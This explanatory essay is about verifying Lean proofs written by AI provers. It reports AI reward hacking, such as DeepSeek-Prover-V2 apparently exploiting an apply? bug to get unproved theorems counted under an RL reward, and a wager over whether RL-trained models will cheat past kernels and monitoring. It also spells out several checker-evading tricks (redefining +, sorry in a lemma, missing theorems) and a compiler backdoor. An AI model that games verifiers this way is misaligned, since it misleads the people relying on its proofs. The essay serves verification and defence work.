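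The bugs hardly matter for honest authors. According to Lean's release notes for 4.34.0 (2026), all three of the bugs they highlight needed deliberately constructed input, and a project that only compiles its own code was not at risk. This is believable, because a mathematician who makes a sign error doesn't also accidentally send the kernel a malformed type through a metaprogram or overflow a 32-bit counter. Three of OpenAI's papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. Even a kernel with all eight bugs would have rejected an ordinary proof with a wrong sign in it.

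But the argument depends on nobody looking for strange inputs, and AI systems now do. De Moura (2026) writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities, including in Lean's kernel. The people who directed the searches behind the Lean fixes reported what they found, but when a developer trains a model by rewarding every proof that Lean accepts, a false proof that gets through earns the same reward as a true one.

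In the LessWrong post, two writers signing as Max and Thomas have staked $256 on whether a false AI-written proof will fool the Lean community within a year. To count, the proof must pass comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers must spend time discussing it on Lean Zulip. The flaw must then go undiscovered for at least 48 hours. It can be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement of the theorem.

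Max, who has worked in formal methods and cybersecurity, bets that this will happen, arguing that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat and that they will do the same in Lean. He also points out that OpenAI's models may have found some of the soundness bugs by cheating during training rather than in a deliberate search. This seems unlikely for the first batch, since de Moura describes Selsam as helping Lean's developers with a system built for security work. The release notes for the later batch mention only "internal models", so it's unclear how those bugs were found.

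Thomas, who writes and reviews metaprograms for Mathlib, bets against this. He expects more soundness bugs and expects AI systems to exploit them, but thinks people will notice quickly. An exploit has to do something unusual, and there are many ways to inspect a Lean proof. For example, anyone who converts the Collatz declaration back to source code and compiles it gets an error, and a program could run this test on every declaration in a proof. People who reviewed Kumar's proof recognized it as a cheat, and Claude could too.

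Thomas's argument is strongest for small proofs. Kumar's target was a famous open problem, so everyone was suspicious from the start, and there was little code to search. The argument is weaker for a proof as long as Anthropic's of Fermat's Last Theorem. Thomas himself worries about an exploit hidden in a very large package, and admits that one can be spread over many places that each look reasonable alone. Automated tests would still run on a proof that size, but they'd find only the kinds of trick that someone had thought to test for.

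### Does an exploit of one kernel fail on another?

In March 2026, de Moura claimed that a proof that exploits a bug in one kernel will fail on another. The idea is that separate programmers working in different languages are unlikely to make the same mistake. Four of the summer's bugs are good tests of this claim because there is information about how other checkers handled them.

| Bug | Official kernel | Nanoda | Lean4lean |
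|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom parameter (Collatz) | Accepted the false proof | Old version accepted it because of another bug; the fixed version rejects it | Had the same bug |
| Equality cache | Accepted | Rejects | Rejects |
| Test for propositions | Accepted | Accepted | Probably not affected |
| Reference counter | Vulnerable with 18 GB of free memory | Not affected | Runs on the same runtime |

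The claim was wrong as a general rule. Two kernels that different people had written in different languages both accepted the false proof based on the test for propositions. Lean4lean shared the Collatz bug because its author had copied the design of the official code. The old version of nanoda accepted the Collatz proof because the proof combined two bugs, and any attacker who knows which checkers the victim will run can combine bugs in the same way.

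Results from the Lean Kernel Arena add two more exceptions, the less-known checkers rpylean and nyaya. Both accept a false proof based on the equality cache in Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*. Rpylean rejects the Collatz exploit in Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, but nyaya crashes on it.

The claim survives in a weaker form, which is that someone who ran all three programs and required them to agree would probably have been safe from all four bugs. For each bug, at least one of nanoda and lean4lean, in the version current at the time, would have rejected the false proof or is believed to have been immune. In June, Lean's website had made only the more careful claim that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone (Lean, 2026).

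How much a second checker helps depends on what it shares with the first. Lean4lean is written in Lean, so it offers little protection against a fault in Lean's runtime, whereas nanoda, written in Rust, does protect against one. Lean4lean also didn't help with a bug in the rules for inductive types, because it had inherited those rules. On the test for propositions, however, lean4lean was believed to be safe and nanoda was not. In the Collatz case, a third checker with the same code for inductive types and the same runtime would not have helped.

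Paulson's doubts about independent checkers are still partly justified. In each of these cases, a person or an AI system found the bug by looking for it, and the disagreement between the checkers only confirmed it. None of the eight bugs was discovered because two kernels disagreed about a proof submitted in good faith.

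## How is a proof from an untrusted AI checked in practice?

How much checking a Lean proof needs depends on who wrote it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs from malicious ones. A proof is honest if its author wants it to be valid, even if it contains mistakes, including ones caused by bugs in tactics. A malicious proof contains code meant to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the computer. The manual treats all unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

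The label describes what the checks must withstand, whatever the author's motives. A model trained to get proofs accepted can, after enough attempts, find tricks that an honest author would never stumble on. One model had already learned such a trick by the spring of 2025.

### The theorem that disappeared

On 30 April 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that writes Lean proofs, in a large and a small version. DeepSeek trained it with a reward of 1 for each proof that Lean verified and 0 for any other (Ren, Shao and colleagues, *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, 2025). In each round of training, the model made 32 attempts at each of 256 problems.

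The next day, Wang Jingting pointed out in the Lean Zulip thread *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025) that both sample proofs in the paper's appendix used `apply?` and did almost nothing else. `apply?` is a search command that suggests library theorems that might help and leaves a gap in the proof, just as `sorry` does.

Lean is supposed to warn about such gaps. Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, reduced the problem to a three-line "proof" of False and worked out why Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, accepted it in silence:

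1. `apply?` filled the gap with a placeholder that meant "Lean has already reported an error here". Lean had reported nothing.
2. The proof also contained a mistake about universe levels, and Lean prepared an error message about it.
3. The message contained the placeholder. Lean hides such messages, because the user should already have seen the original error.
4. The mistake still made Lean stop, before it had sent the theorem to the kernel and before it would have warned about the gap.

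Lean showed no errors even though the theorem didn't exist. Kim Morrison, who works on Lean, called this a user-interface bug rather than a soundness bug, because any later proof that cites the theorem fails with "unknown identifier". That is correct, but DeepSeek's software only checked Lean's messages, so it didn't detect that the theorem was missing.

*DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, 2025) counted at least three affected proofs. One was for miniF2F, a set of competition problems, and two were the small model's solutions to problems from PutnamBench, a harder set. Three proofs barely change a benchmark score, but the small model seems to have used the trick repeatedly. It had beaten the large model on some problems by using functions on cardinal numbers, which DeepSeek's paper presented as a skill discovered by reinforcement learning. Those functions make it easy to cause the mistake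 in universe levels. *LeanTree* (2025) suggests that the skill may have been exploiting `apply?`.

In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) ran the small model on PutnamBench and still found proofs that had gaps even though they compiled and passed the usual scan for the word `sorry`. They discarded 4 proofs when the model got 32 attempts per problem and 8 when it got 128. With tree search added, they discarded 11 and 19, respectively.

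### Four levels of checking

The manual describes four checks, from weakest to strongest.

The weakest check is to look at the editor, which shows two blue check marks next to a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. A build without errors or warnings gives the same assurance. Either result rules out an unfinished proof of that theorem and accidental bugs in tactics. But the marks also appear when the theorem relies on an earlier lemma that contains `sorry`, so the user is trusting everything the proof imports.

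The command `#print axioms` closes that hole by listing every axiom a theorem rests on. Only Lean's three standard axioms should appear. They make equivalent propositions equal, provide a form of the axiom of choice, and govern quotients. A gap anywhere in the proof's dependencies appears as `sorryAx`. Native evaluation also appears in the list, and it requires the user to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. In 2025 a Zulip user called GasStationManager found native evaluation in 11 of the miniF2F solutions by Kimina-Prover, another AI model. The command would also have exposed DeepSeek's missing theorems, because it returns an error when a theorem doesn't exist. However, it runs in the same Lean session as the untrusted code, and a metaprogram can change what it prints.

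A third tool, lean4checker, reads the compiled files that a build produces and sends every declaration to the kernel again. It catches metaprograms that add a theorem to Lean's records without a kernel check. It doesn't check which axioms a proof uses or whether the files contain the promised theorem. In the DeepSeek case, it reported no problem because there was nothing to check. It also assumes that the compiled files are well formed, and it runs only after the build has executed the author's code.

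A two-line trick in *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) passes all three checks:

`local instance instNatAdd : Add Nat := Nat.mul`

`theorem foo : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl`

The first line makes `+` mean multiplication. The kernel correctly accepts the proof because 1 × 0 is 0, but a reader who sees only the theorem will think Lean has proved 1 + 0 = 0.

The manual's "gold standard" is comparator, which compares the proved theorem with a statement the recipient wrote. The table shows how each check performs alone against four tricks.

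| Trick | Editor or build | `#print axioms` | lean4checker | comparator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `sorry` in an earlier lemma | Misses it | Catches it | Misses it | Catches it |
| Theorem added without a kernel check | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
| DeepSeek's missing theorem | Misses it | Catches it | Misses it | Catches it |
| New meaning for `+` | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |

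### One submission through comparator

GasStationManager wrote SafeVerify, a predecessor of Comparator. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package directory, SafeVerify compares a file of statements with a file of proofs, replays the proofs and allows only the three standard axioms. After the DeepSeek case, Rute asked for an official tool of this kind. In October 2025 Henrik Böving, of the organisation that develops Lean, described one in the thread *FRO's new verifier* (Rute, 2025).

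Böving's demonstration asks for a proof of modus ponens. The recipient writes the statement in a file called `Challenge.lean`, with `sorry` in place of a proof:

`theorem mp : ∀ (P Q : Prop), P → (P → Q) → Q := sorry`

A settings file names the theorem and the permitted axioms. The AI submits `Solution.lean`, which has the same statement and the proof term `fun _ _ hp hpq => hpq hp`. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's documentation, the submission then goes through these steps:

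1. Comparator builds and exports the challenge, then builds the solution in a sandbox. Code in the solution can read files on the computer but can write to almost nothing outside the project's build folder, so it can't edit the challenge.
2. A separate program, also in a sandbox, exports the compiled solution as plain data. Comparator never loads the compiled file itself, because Lean follows the memory pointers in such files blindly. A booby-trapped file could at worst take over the exporter, which can only pass data on.
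3. Comparator looks for `mp` in both exports. The two statements must match symbol by symbol, and so must every definition they depend on.
4. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. It sends everything in the solution's export to Lean's kernel and, if the recipient wants, to nanoda as well.

A solution that redefines `+` fails at step 3, because its `+` refers to a different definition from the challenge's. DeepSeek's solution fails there too, because its theorem is missing. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) says that comparator doesn't address the `apply?` bug, but this seems to be a mistake, since Böving had explained that comparator doesn't accept a theorem that is absent from the compiled files.

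The comparison and kernel steps took 176 lines of code in October 2025. The sandbox is much larger, and the user has to trust both it and the operating system it runs on. The documentation includes a workaround for one vulnerability in the sandbox.

Comparator also assumes that nobody has compiled the solution on the same machine before, because the solution's code could have altered the challenge file. This is awkward for people who spend weeks on a proof with AI. In *Does anyone use Comparator?* (Rute, 2025), Boris Alexeev, who has used AI on many problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, said the assumption didn't fit his work at all. Rute suggested keeping the challenge somewhere safe and running the final check on a fresh machine. He also thought such attacks were beyond the AI systems of December 2025, but that has not been a safe assumption since the kernel exploits of the following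 summer.

Some challenges ask for a definition as well as a proof. For example, a challenge might ask for a proposition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, where the intended answer is "true" or "false". A solution can give the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one step. Comparator accepts this solution, so someone has to look at the answer.

Few people used comparator at first. Zhu said that the team behind Seed-Prover, another AI prover, had used neither comparator nor SafeVerify, and Alexeev relied on a homemade script that he called "definitely easily exploitable". Comparator has since been adopted by an official benchmark, Reservoir's *Lean Eval*, which counts a problem as solved only if comparator accepts the solution.

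### The strictest check is too slow for training

Comparator took 20 seconds on one processor core to check a proof of an Erdős problem. That is fine for a final verdict but slow for reinforcement learning, where expensive chips sit idle until the rewards arrive. Böving guessed that a training check would have to take a second or less. One round of DeepSeek's training produced 8,192 proofs, and at 20 seconds each they would take about 45 hours on one core. (The real figure would be lower, because proofs that don't compile need no further check.)

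Faster kernels wouldn't help much, since building, exporting and reading files took most of the 20 seconds. A better shortcut is to treat a trusted library's theorems as axioms, which avoids rechecking their proofs. Böving didn't want a fast mode in comparator, because he thought "it passed comparator" should have only one meaning. Rute agreed that the final check should be strict, but warned that without a fast tool, developers would unknowingly train models to exploit Lean's front end. For example, if a model gets feedback that its proof passed the tactics but failed the kernel, it might switch the kernel off.

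Training rewards models for passing weaker checks than their final results have to pass. I expect most cheating to start during training, and a strict final check can't undo what the model has learned.

In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, GasStationManager (2025) assumes that checkers will always have some bugs. One proposal is to put false statements, or "canaries", among the training problems, so that a "proof" of one reveals a fault in the checker. But developers who discard every model caught this way may end up with models that avoid the canaries and cheat elsewhere. Another proposal is to have a second model read the proofs without access to Lean. GasStationManager tried this with OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Both spotted the `apply?` in DeepSeek's miniF2F proof, but they also rejected a valid proof because they couldn't follow its tactics.

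### What do several kernels add?

Comparator's verdict is only as reliable as the kernels it calls, and many are now available. Breitner opened the Lean Kernel Arena in January 2026. Breitner (2026) reports in *Lean Kernel Arena* that the site had five checkers on 25 February and that writing its tests had already exposed faults in nanoda and lean4lean. By late November it had 36 entries, including checkers written in COBOL, assembly language and TeX, a typesetting language. The fastest needs about a minute of processor time to check Mathlib, compared with 34 minutes for the official kernel.

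Suppose a false proof has a 1 in 100 chance of getting past any one checker. If the checkers' faults are independent, its chance of getting past three is (1/100)³, or one in a million. If the chance is p for each of k checkers, the chance of getting past them all is pᵏ. With p = 1/100, each extra checker divides that chance by 100.

This calculation fails when checkers share code. Many Arena entries are ports or variants of one another. Kefir, for example, appears twice, as two builds of the same source code. If one fault in ten is common to all the checkers, a false proof gets past all of them at least 1/10 × 1/100 of the time, or one time in a thousand. Adding more checkers with the same fault does not lower that figure.

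Programmers who share no code can still misunderstand the same rule. Breitner noted in February that checkers had no clear specification beyond the behaviour of the official kernel. Nine of the 36 entries accept at least one invalid proof, and six of those nine accept the same one, a test of recursors for nested types. The six are written in five languages and, judging by their names, belong to four families. If the seven families with errors had made their mistakes at random among the 97 invalid proofs, four of them would have accepted the same proof only about once in 300 tries. Some proofs are harder to reject than others. The official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean and con-leche accept none of the 97, although that mostly shows that they resist known tricks.

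The calculation also treats a false proof as a random event, but an attacker can keep trying. With a one-in-a-million chance per attempt, a million independent attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At DeepSeek's rate, a million attempts take 122 rounds of training. An attacker who can read the checkers' source code doesn't have to guess. The Collatz "disproof" got past two kernels by exploiting a different bug in each.

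Extra checkers still make an attacker's work harder, but requiring all of them to agree will sometimes keep a correct proof from being accepted. Of the 150 valid proofs in the Arena, nanoda fails to accept 2, con-leche 6 and lean4lean 7.

Max and Thomas's September 2026 wager is about what happens if a false proof passes all of these checks. Max expects AI companies to train heavily against Lean because few other fields offer such a clear automatic reward. Both worry that a model that has learned to defeat the kernel and a company's monitoring systems could also fool many people. The DeepSeek case is weaker evidence that a model could fool people, since its trick was obvious to anyone who read the proof.

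Thomas is confident that people would notice an exploit, partly because a kernel exploit would have to be in the export file. That file can't run code, so experts can safely load it into a fresh copy of Lean and examine every declaration. But they would have few reasons to look if the proof had already passed comparator and several kernels.

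## Who checks the checker?

Extra checkers make it harder for a false proof to get through, but each one is another program that may contain bugs. A more ambitious approach is to state a checker's correctness as a theorem and prove it in a proof assistant, but then another checker has to accept that proof. The regress has to stop somewhere, and projects differ in where they stop it.

### What Gödel's theorem rules out

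In *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, Kang and Kim (2026) distinguish two properties that people tend to confuse. A checker is sound if it accepts only proofs that follow the rules of its logic. A logic is consistent if its rules never lead to a contradiction. Neither property implies the other. A sound checker for an inconsistent logic will accept a proof of False, and a buggy checker for a consistent logic may accept one too.

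Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem concerns consistency. It says that a consistent logic with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, and the logics of Lean, Rocq and HOL Light all have enough. Suppose someone proved in Lean that a checker which accepts every valid Lean proof never accepts a proof of False. It would follow that no valid proof of False exists, so Lean would have proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, this can happen only if Lean is inconsistent. (An inconsistent logic proves everything, including its own consistency, so such a proof would be poor evidence anyway.)

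A project can get around the limit in two ways. It can prove only that the program implements the rules, and leave open whether the rules are consistent. Or it can assume an extra axiom strong enough to imply consistency, but justifying that axiom would require a still stronger theory. Kang and Kim think the trade is worthwhile, because the consistency of a logic is a single assumption that all its proofs share and that people have studied for a century.

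For many theorems, a logic's consistency is enough to ensure that a theorem it proves is true. Suppose a logic proved Fermat's Last Theorem and the theorem were false. Then some positive integers would satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ with n greater than 2, and the logic could prove this by arithmetic. It would prove both the theorem and its negation, so it would be inconsistent. The same argument works for any claim that a finite calculation could refute if the claim were false.

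### MetaRocq assumes that calculation ends

MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, is a project by Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues to verify a checker for Rocq inside Rocq. They specified Rocq's typing rules, wrote a checker, and proved that it accepts every term the rules allow and no others. During the work they found that Rocq's official checker rejected some terms it should have accepted, which was fixed in version 8.14.

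The checker's correctness proof assumes as an axiom that calculation on a well-typed term always ends. The checker calculates to compare terms, so the axiom is needed to show that it always gives an answer. The axiom also implies that Rocq is consistent. If there were a proof of False that used no axioms, calculating it until nothing was left to do would give a result that starts with a constructor of False, just as a fully calculated natural number starts with `zero` or `succ`. False has no constructors, so no such proof can exist. By Gödel's theorem, Rocq therefore can't prove the axiom unless Rocq is inconsistent.

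MetaRocq also assumes that the termination guard for recursive functions works. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, points out that the guard has caused soundness bugs, which makes this an uncomfortable assumption. He adds that in 2024 the verified checker couldn't yet process Rocq's standard library, because it lacked two features of the real kernel.

The proof is about a program written in Rocq's own language. Users run it by extracting it to OCaml. Sozeau and colleagues verified the step that removes types and proofs, but users still have to trust the OCaml compiler and the Rocq kernel that checked the whole development.

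### Lean4Lean is unfinished where it matters most

MetaRocq's central axiom, that calculation always ends, would be false for Lean. In a logic with some of Lean's features, Andreas Abel and Thierry Coquand found a term whose calculation never ends. Carneiro built a version in Lean that makes the equality check run forever on a simple equation. This doesn't make Lean inconsistent, because its consistency argument interprets types as sets and doesn't depend on calculation ending.

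Mario Carneiro's lean4lean therefore has a counter that certain nested calls each reduce by one. When the counter reaches zero, the checker stops with an error. This can make it reject a valid proof but never accept an invalid one. In 2024 the limit was 1,000, which was enough to check all of Mathlib. It is probably the limit that Sutherland had to raise for the Riemann proof.

Carneiro's specification of Lean's logic has six kinds of expression, while the kernel's data structure has twelve. For example, the specification has no number literals, so 5 becomes the successor function applied five times to zero. The theorems connect the two versions. For the equality check, the theorem to prove is that if the program reports two well-typed terms as equal, the specification's rules can derive their equality.

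The final 2026 version of Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* proves such theorems for parts of the checker. The work has exposed one soundness bug in the kernel, which Lean's developers have fixed. But the specification doesn't yet define which calculation rules a valid inductive declaration may add, and Carneiro calls this the largest remaining piece of theoretical work. The checker handles inductive types in practice, but there is no proof that it does so correctly, and the Collatz bug was in this code.

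The underlying mathematics also has a problem. In his 2019 thesis, Carneiro gave a pen-and-paper proof that a term in Lean has only one type, up to definitional equality. While formalising the proof, he found an error in a technical lemma. He still believes the result is true. The consistency argument doesn't depend on it, but a correctness proof for the checker needs it in some form.

Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes the program, a port of the official C++ kernel, as "not really an independent implementation". The two programs also share the data structure for expressions. Carneiro sees an advantage in the close copying, because if both programs do the same things in the same order, a proof about lean4lean is also strong evidence about the C++ code. That is reasonable, but the benefit depends on a finished proof, and the shared bugs are already a problem.

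Lean4lean is practical for everyday use, taking 40 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib, about 20% longer than the official kernel. It fails seven valid tests, including a 1.5-gigabyte file named after the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations, so very large proofs can still be a problem. Con-leche, unlike lean4lean, already has its soundness proof.

### Candle's proof reaches the machine code

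Candle is a version of HOL Light that Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen, Ramana Kumar and Thomas Sewell published in 2022. Their theorem says that every theorem the running program exports is true in higher-order logic, the logic of HOL Light. They proved it in HOL4, a related proof assistant, in several layers:

1. Each inference rule leads from true statements to true statements, where "true" has a definition in terms of sets.
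2. The kernel's functions implement these rules.
3. No other code in the system can create a theorem without calling the kernel.
4. The machine code behaves as the source code does. This layer comes from CakeML, a verified compiler.

In the LCF architecture, a loophole in the programming language could let someone forge a theorem. Layer 3 addresses this weakness. Users of the original HOL Light have to trust OCaml to prevent such forgery, while Candle users have a proof that it is prevented.

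HOL4's logic is about as strong as HOL Light's, so Gödel's theorem applies here too. The proof therefore assumes that a sufficiently large universe of sets exists, which most mathematicians would readily accept. Users also have to trust HOL4's kernel, the formal description of the processor, the operating system's handling of input and output, and the hardware.

Candle's guarantee is stronger than MetaRocq's or lean4lean's, and HOL Light's small kernel helped make it feasible. But Candle can't check Lean's export files. A 17-million-line Lean proof would first need to be translated into higher-order logic, which has no counterpart for some of Lean's features.

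### Metamath Zero would check its own binary

Carneiro also designed Metamath Zero, which he introduced in 2020 as a "theorem prover prover". It keeps axioms, definitions and theorem statements in a readable text file and proofs in a separate binary file, so people need to read only the text file. The format is so simple that the checker verified Metamath's main library in under 200 milliseconds.

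The plan is to describe the instructions of an ordinary x86 processor in Metamath Zero, along with the system's own rules, and then prove a theorem about the exact bytes of the checker's executable file. By this theorem, if the program runs and reports success, every statement in the text file would have a valid proof. Gödel's theorem is no obstacle, because the plan doesn't involve proving that the axioms are consistent. Users wouldn't have to trust a compiler either, because the proof is about the bytes that run.

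In 2020, using Metamath Zero to verify the machine code of its own checker was a goal. The biography for a talk by Carneiro (2026), *Lean4Lean*, describes Metamath Zero as able to do this, but doesn't mention a finished proof.

Self-verification can be circular, because a checker rigged to accept everything would also accept the proof of its own correctness. The proof is useful only if something else checks it, such as a person or a different program. This is one reason Metamath Zero supports translation into other proof languages. Similarly, one of the valid tests in the Lean Kernel Arena is called con-leche and presumably contains the code and proof of the checker with that name. Con-leche accepts the test, which shows little, but the official kernel and nanoda also accept it.

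### Simplifying declarations before checking them

Much of the trouble in Lean comes from nested inductive types. Lean 3, the previous version, kept them out of the kernel. According to Carneiro, other software simulated nested types with simple ones, and the kernel checked only the simple ones. This was slow and didn't cover every case, so Lean 4 moved the work into the kernel. The kernel temporarily turns a tree type whose nodes contain a list of trees into two types, one for trees and one for lists of trees.

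Breitner's August tool, lean-inductive-models, moves work back out of the kernel by rebuilding inductive types from five basic ones. A kernel then checks each rebuilt type, and the proofs about its recursor, like any other Lean code.

The tool can be as complicated as necessary, because the kernel rejects any faulty construction that the tool produces. Translation validation uses the same idea, checking each output of a translator instead of proving the translator correct once. For the paradoxical type `Bad`, no suitable construction exists unless Lean is already inconsistent. A verified kernel for the basic types could then cover the rest, making the gap in lean4lean's proof much smaller.

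People had doubted whether such translations could cover everything. In a 2024 discussion on Lean Zulip, someone who had written an experimental translation from nested types to mutually defined ones was confident it would work in most cases, but it still failed on very complex examples. By November 2026 the Arena had an entry called ind-models, which judging by its name is based on Breitner's tool. In Lean's results it rejects all 97 invalid proofs, accepts all 150 valid ones, and rejects the Collatz exploit. It takes 36 minutes to check Mathlib, about 7% longer than the official kernel, but 129 times as long on one speed test of projections.

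### The compiler and the hardware

A proof about a checker's source code doesn't help if the compiler tampers with the result. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described how to do this in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*:

1. Change the C compiler's source code so that, when it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
2. Add a second change, so that when the compiler compiles its own source code, it inserts both changes into the new compiler.
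3. Compile this source code once, install the resulting compiler, and restore the original source code.

Every compiler later built from the clean source code with this installed version will contain both changes, and nobody can find them by reading the source. An attacker could target a proof checker the same way, by making the compiler insert an instruction to accept any proof that contains a certain name. Lean is written mostly in Lean, so it must be built with an earlier version of Lean, as this attack requires.

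In 2005, David A. Wheeler published a defence called diverse double-compiling. Suppose we have a compiler's source code and an executable that the compiler supposedly produced by compiling that source. We first compile the source with an unrelated compiler. The resulting executable will contain different machine code from the suspect one, because the unrelated compiler generates code differently, but it should behave identically. We then use it to compile the source again. If compilation is deterministic, the result should match the suspect executable bit for bit. A hidden change like Thompson's would show up as a difference, unless the unrelated compiler contained a matching one.

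Wheeler later applied the method to GCC, a widely used C compiler. A match shows that the executable corresponds to its source code, but the source code can still be wrong. Running checkers written in several programming languages takes less work but gives only some of the same protection, because compilers for different languages often share components. For example, the standard Rust compiler and the C++ compiler Clang both generate machine code with LLVM.

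The hardware can also fail. Bianca Schroeder, Eduardo Pinheiro and Wolf-Dietrich Weber studied Google's servers in 2009 and found that more than 8% of memory modules had at least one error per year. Error-correcting memory repairs most of these errors, and a second run is very unlikely to repeat the rest. Processor faults can repeat, however. In 2021 Google engineers reported that a few processor cores in every several thousand machines sometimes calculate wrongly without warning, so a second run should use a different machine. In 1994 Intel's Pentium processors were found to give wrong answers to certain divisions. Every chip with that design had the fault, so only a run on a different processor design would have exposed it.

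## Does the proved statement say what was meant?

Comparator and the kernels behind it can check that a proof proves a given formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what its author meant. A formal statement that differs from the intended claim is called a misformalisation, and even a flawless kernel will accept a correct proof of one.

Robert Pollack's 1998 essay *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* separates two questions. A small program can check mechanically whether something is a proof in a given logic, but people have to judge whether the proved formula means what they take it to mean, because that question is informal. *ProofStudio* (Nagashima, 2026) uses the software engineering terms for these two tasks, verification and validation.

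### A one-line proof of Goldbach's conjecture

In 1742 Christian Goldbach conjectured that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Here is a plausible Lean version:

`theorem goldbach : ∀ n : ℕ, n > 2 → Even n → ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime → p + q = n`

In words, for every even n above 2 there are numbers p and q such that, if both are prime, they add up to n. That sounds about right, but the proof is suspiciously short:

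`fun n _ _ => ⟨0, 0, fun h => absurd h.1 Nat.not_prime_zero⟩`

The proof chooses 0 for both p and q. Zero isn't prime, so the claim "if 0 and 0 are prime, then 0 + 0 = n" is true for every n, like any "if" whose condition is false. The kernel is right to accept this. The mistake is the last arrow, which should be an "and":

`∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n`

Now p and q have to be prime and also add up to n, so 0 no longer works and the one-line proof fails.

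A theorem can also be empty because its hypotheses contradict each other. An early version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems for AI provers, had a problem about the smallest period of a repeating sequence. The hypothesis was that no number smaller than N, including 0, is a period. But every sequence repeats after zero steps, so no sequence could meet the hypothesis, and any conclusion followed.

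Other mistakes come from Lean's conventions. A Lean function must return a value for every input, so Lean's library defines division by zero as 0. It also defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers and the square root of −1 as 0, and *ProofVMM* (2026) notes that the greatest lower bound of the empty set is 0 too. With these conventions, users don't have to prove that a denominator is nonzero each time they write a fraction, but they can also prove that some real number x satisfies 1/x = 0, by choosing x = 0.

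### Definitions, axioms and notation

Wrong definitions are harder to spot, because the theorem that uses them can look fine. In January 2026, Freeman, Wang and colleagues discussed a public Lean statement of the Navier–Stokes problem in a Lean Zulip thread, *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes* (2026). Tomas Skrivan noticed that a solution's lifetime had to be a real number, but a solution that lasts forever was defined as one whose lifetime equals infinity, which no real number does. Mirek Olšák then proved in a few lines that, under these definitions, no solution lasts forever.

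The definition of breakdown had a different flaw. Whoever wrote it had given a solution's domain a default value, apparently without realising that users can override defaults. Olšák set the domain to the empty set, where the equations hold trivially, and could then extend any solution past the moment of breakdown. In this formalisation, solutions neither lasted forever nor broke down. Skrivan worried that an AI system might find such a hack and hide it in a long, respectable-looking proof.

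An author can also add an axiom, which `#print axioms` will list. If the list includes more than Lean's three standard axioms, someone has to read the additions and decide whether to believe them. For the Riemann proof, Sutherland also confirmed that no file outside Lean's own core declares an axiom.

`#print axioms` doesn't list assumptions that an author makes part of the theorem. In `theorem main (h : P) : Q`, P is a hypothesis, so the theorem is only "if P, then Q". This is legitimate when the author presents it that way. It can mislead readers when the author claims to have proved Q, or puts P inside a data structure that the theorem takes as input, so that readers have to open another definition to find it.

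Finally, readers can misread a correct formula because of how the software displays it. If a proof assistant printed both variables in "∃ x y, x ≠ y" as x, a true theorem would appear as "∃ x x, x ≠ x", which looks false. Freek Wiedijk called a proof assistant Pollack-inconsistent if it can display a theorem it has proved as text that reads as a false one. His related test is to print a formula, feed the text back in, and check that the result is the same formula. He found that many proof assistants of the time failed this test. Comparator avoids the problem because it compares stored formulas rather than text, but the person who reads the challenge file still has to know what its symbols mean.

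### How common are wrong statements?

Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five Lean benchmarks for comparing AI provers: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. They wrote checkers that scan each statement for known hazards. For example, one checker reports a division unless it can prove from the hypotheses that the denominator isn't zero. Others look for numbers that refute the statement, or try to show that its hypotheses contradict each other.

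The checkers produced 4,833 findings on 10,318 problems. These totals don't measure how many problems are wrong, because most findings are warnings, and some of those are false alarms. The warnings include 1,518 about possible divisions by zero and 796 about subtractions that might be cut off at 0. The totals also count copies, such as seven versions of miniF2F, separately.

A smaller group of 398 findings comes with a certificate, checkable in Lean, that the statement is unprovable or trivially true. Half of these, 199, are axioms in ProverBench, DeepSeek's set of 325 problems. FormalMath has 141 certified findings for its 5,560 problems, or about one for every 39.

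The certified count probably underestimates the number of wrong statements, since the checkers can't compare a statement with what the problem was supposed to mean. One ProofNet exercise, from a linear algebra textbook, is about finite-dimensional spaces, but the Lean version leaves out "finite-dimensional". In ProverBench, the English version of one problem swaps two variables, so even a perfect translation into Lean would be wrong.

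These errors can move benchmark scores in either direction. Ammanamanchi and colleagues hand-corrected 20 problems with certified faults. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals, which were unprovable. After the corrections, DeepSeek's small model solved three and Kimina-Prover solved two. Correcting ProofNet statements that were too weak lowered the provers' scores. The two kinds of error can partly cancel out, so a believable overall score isn't evidence that the statements are right.

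AI provers sometimes expose errors in formal statements by accident. Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, proved a weaker version of Problem 124 on a list of Paul Erdős's problems than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the misformalisation until the system found a trivial proof.

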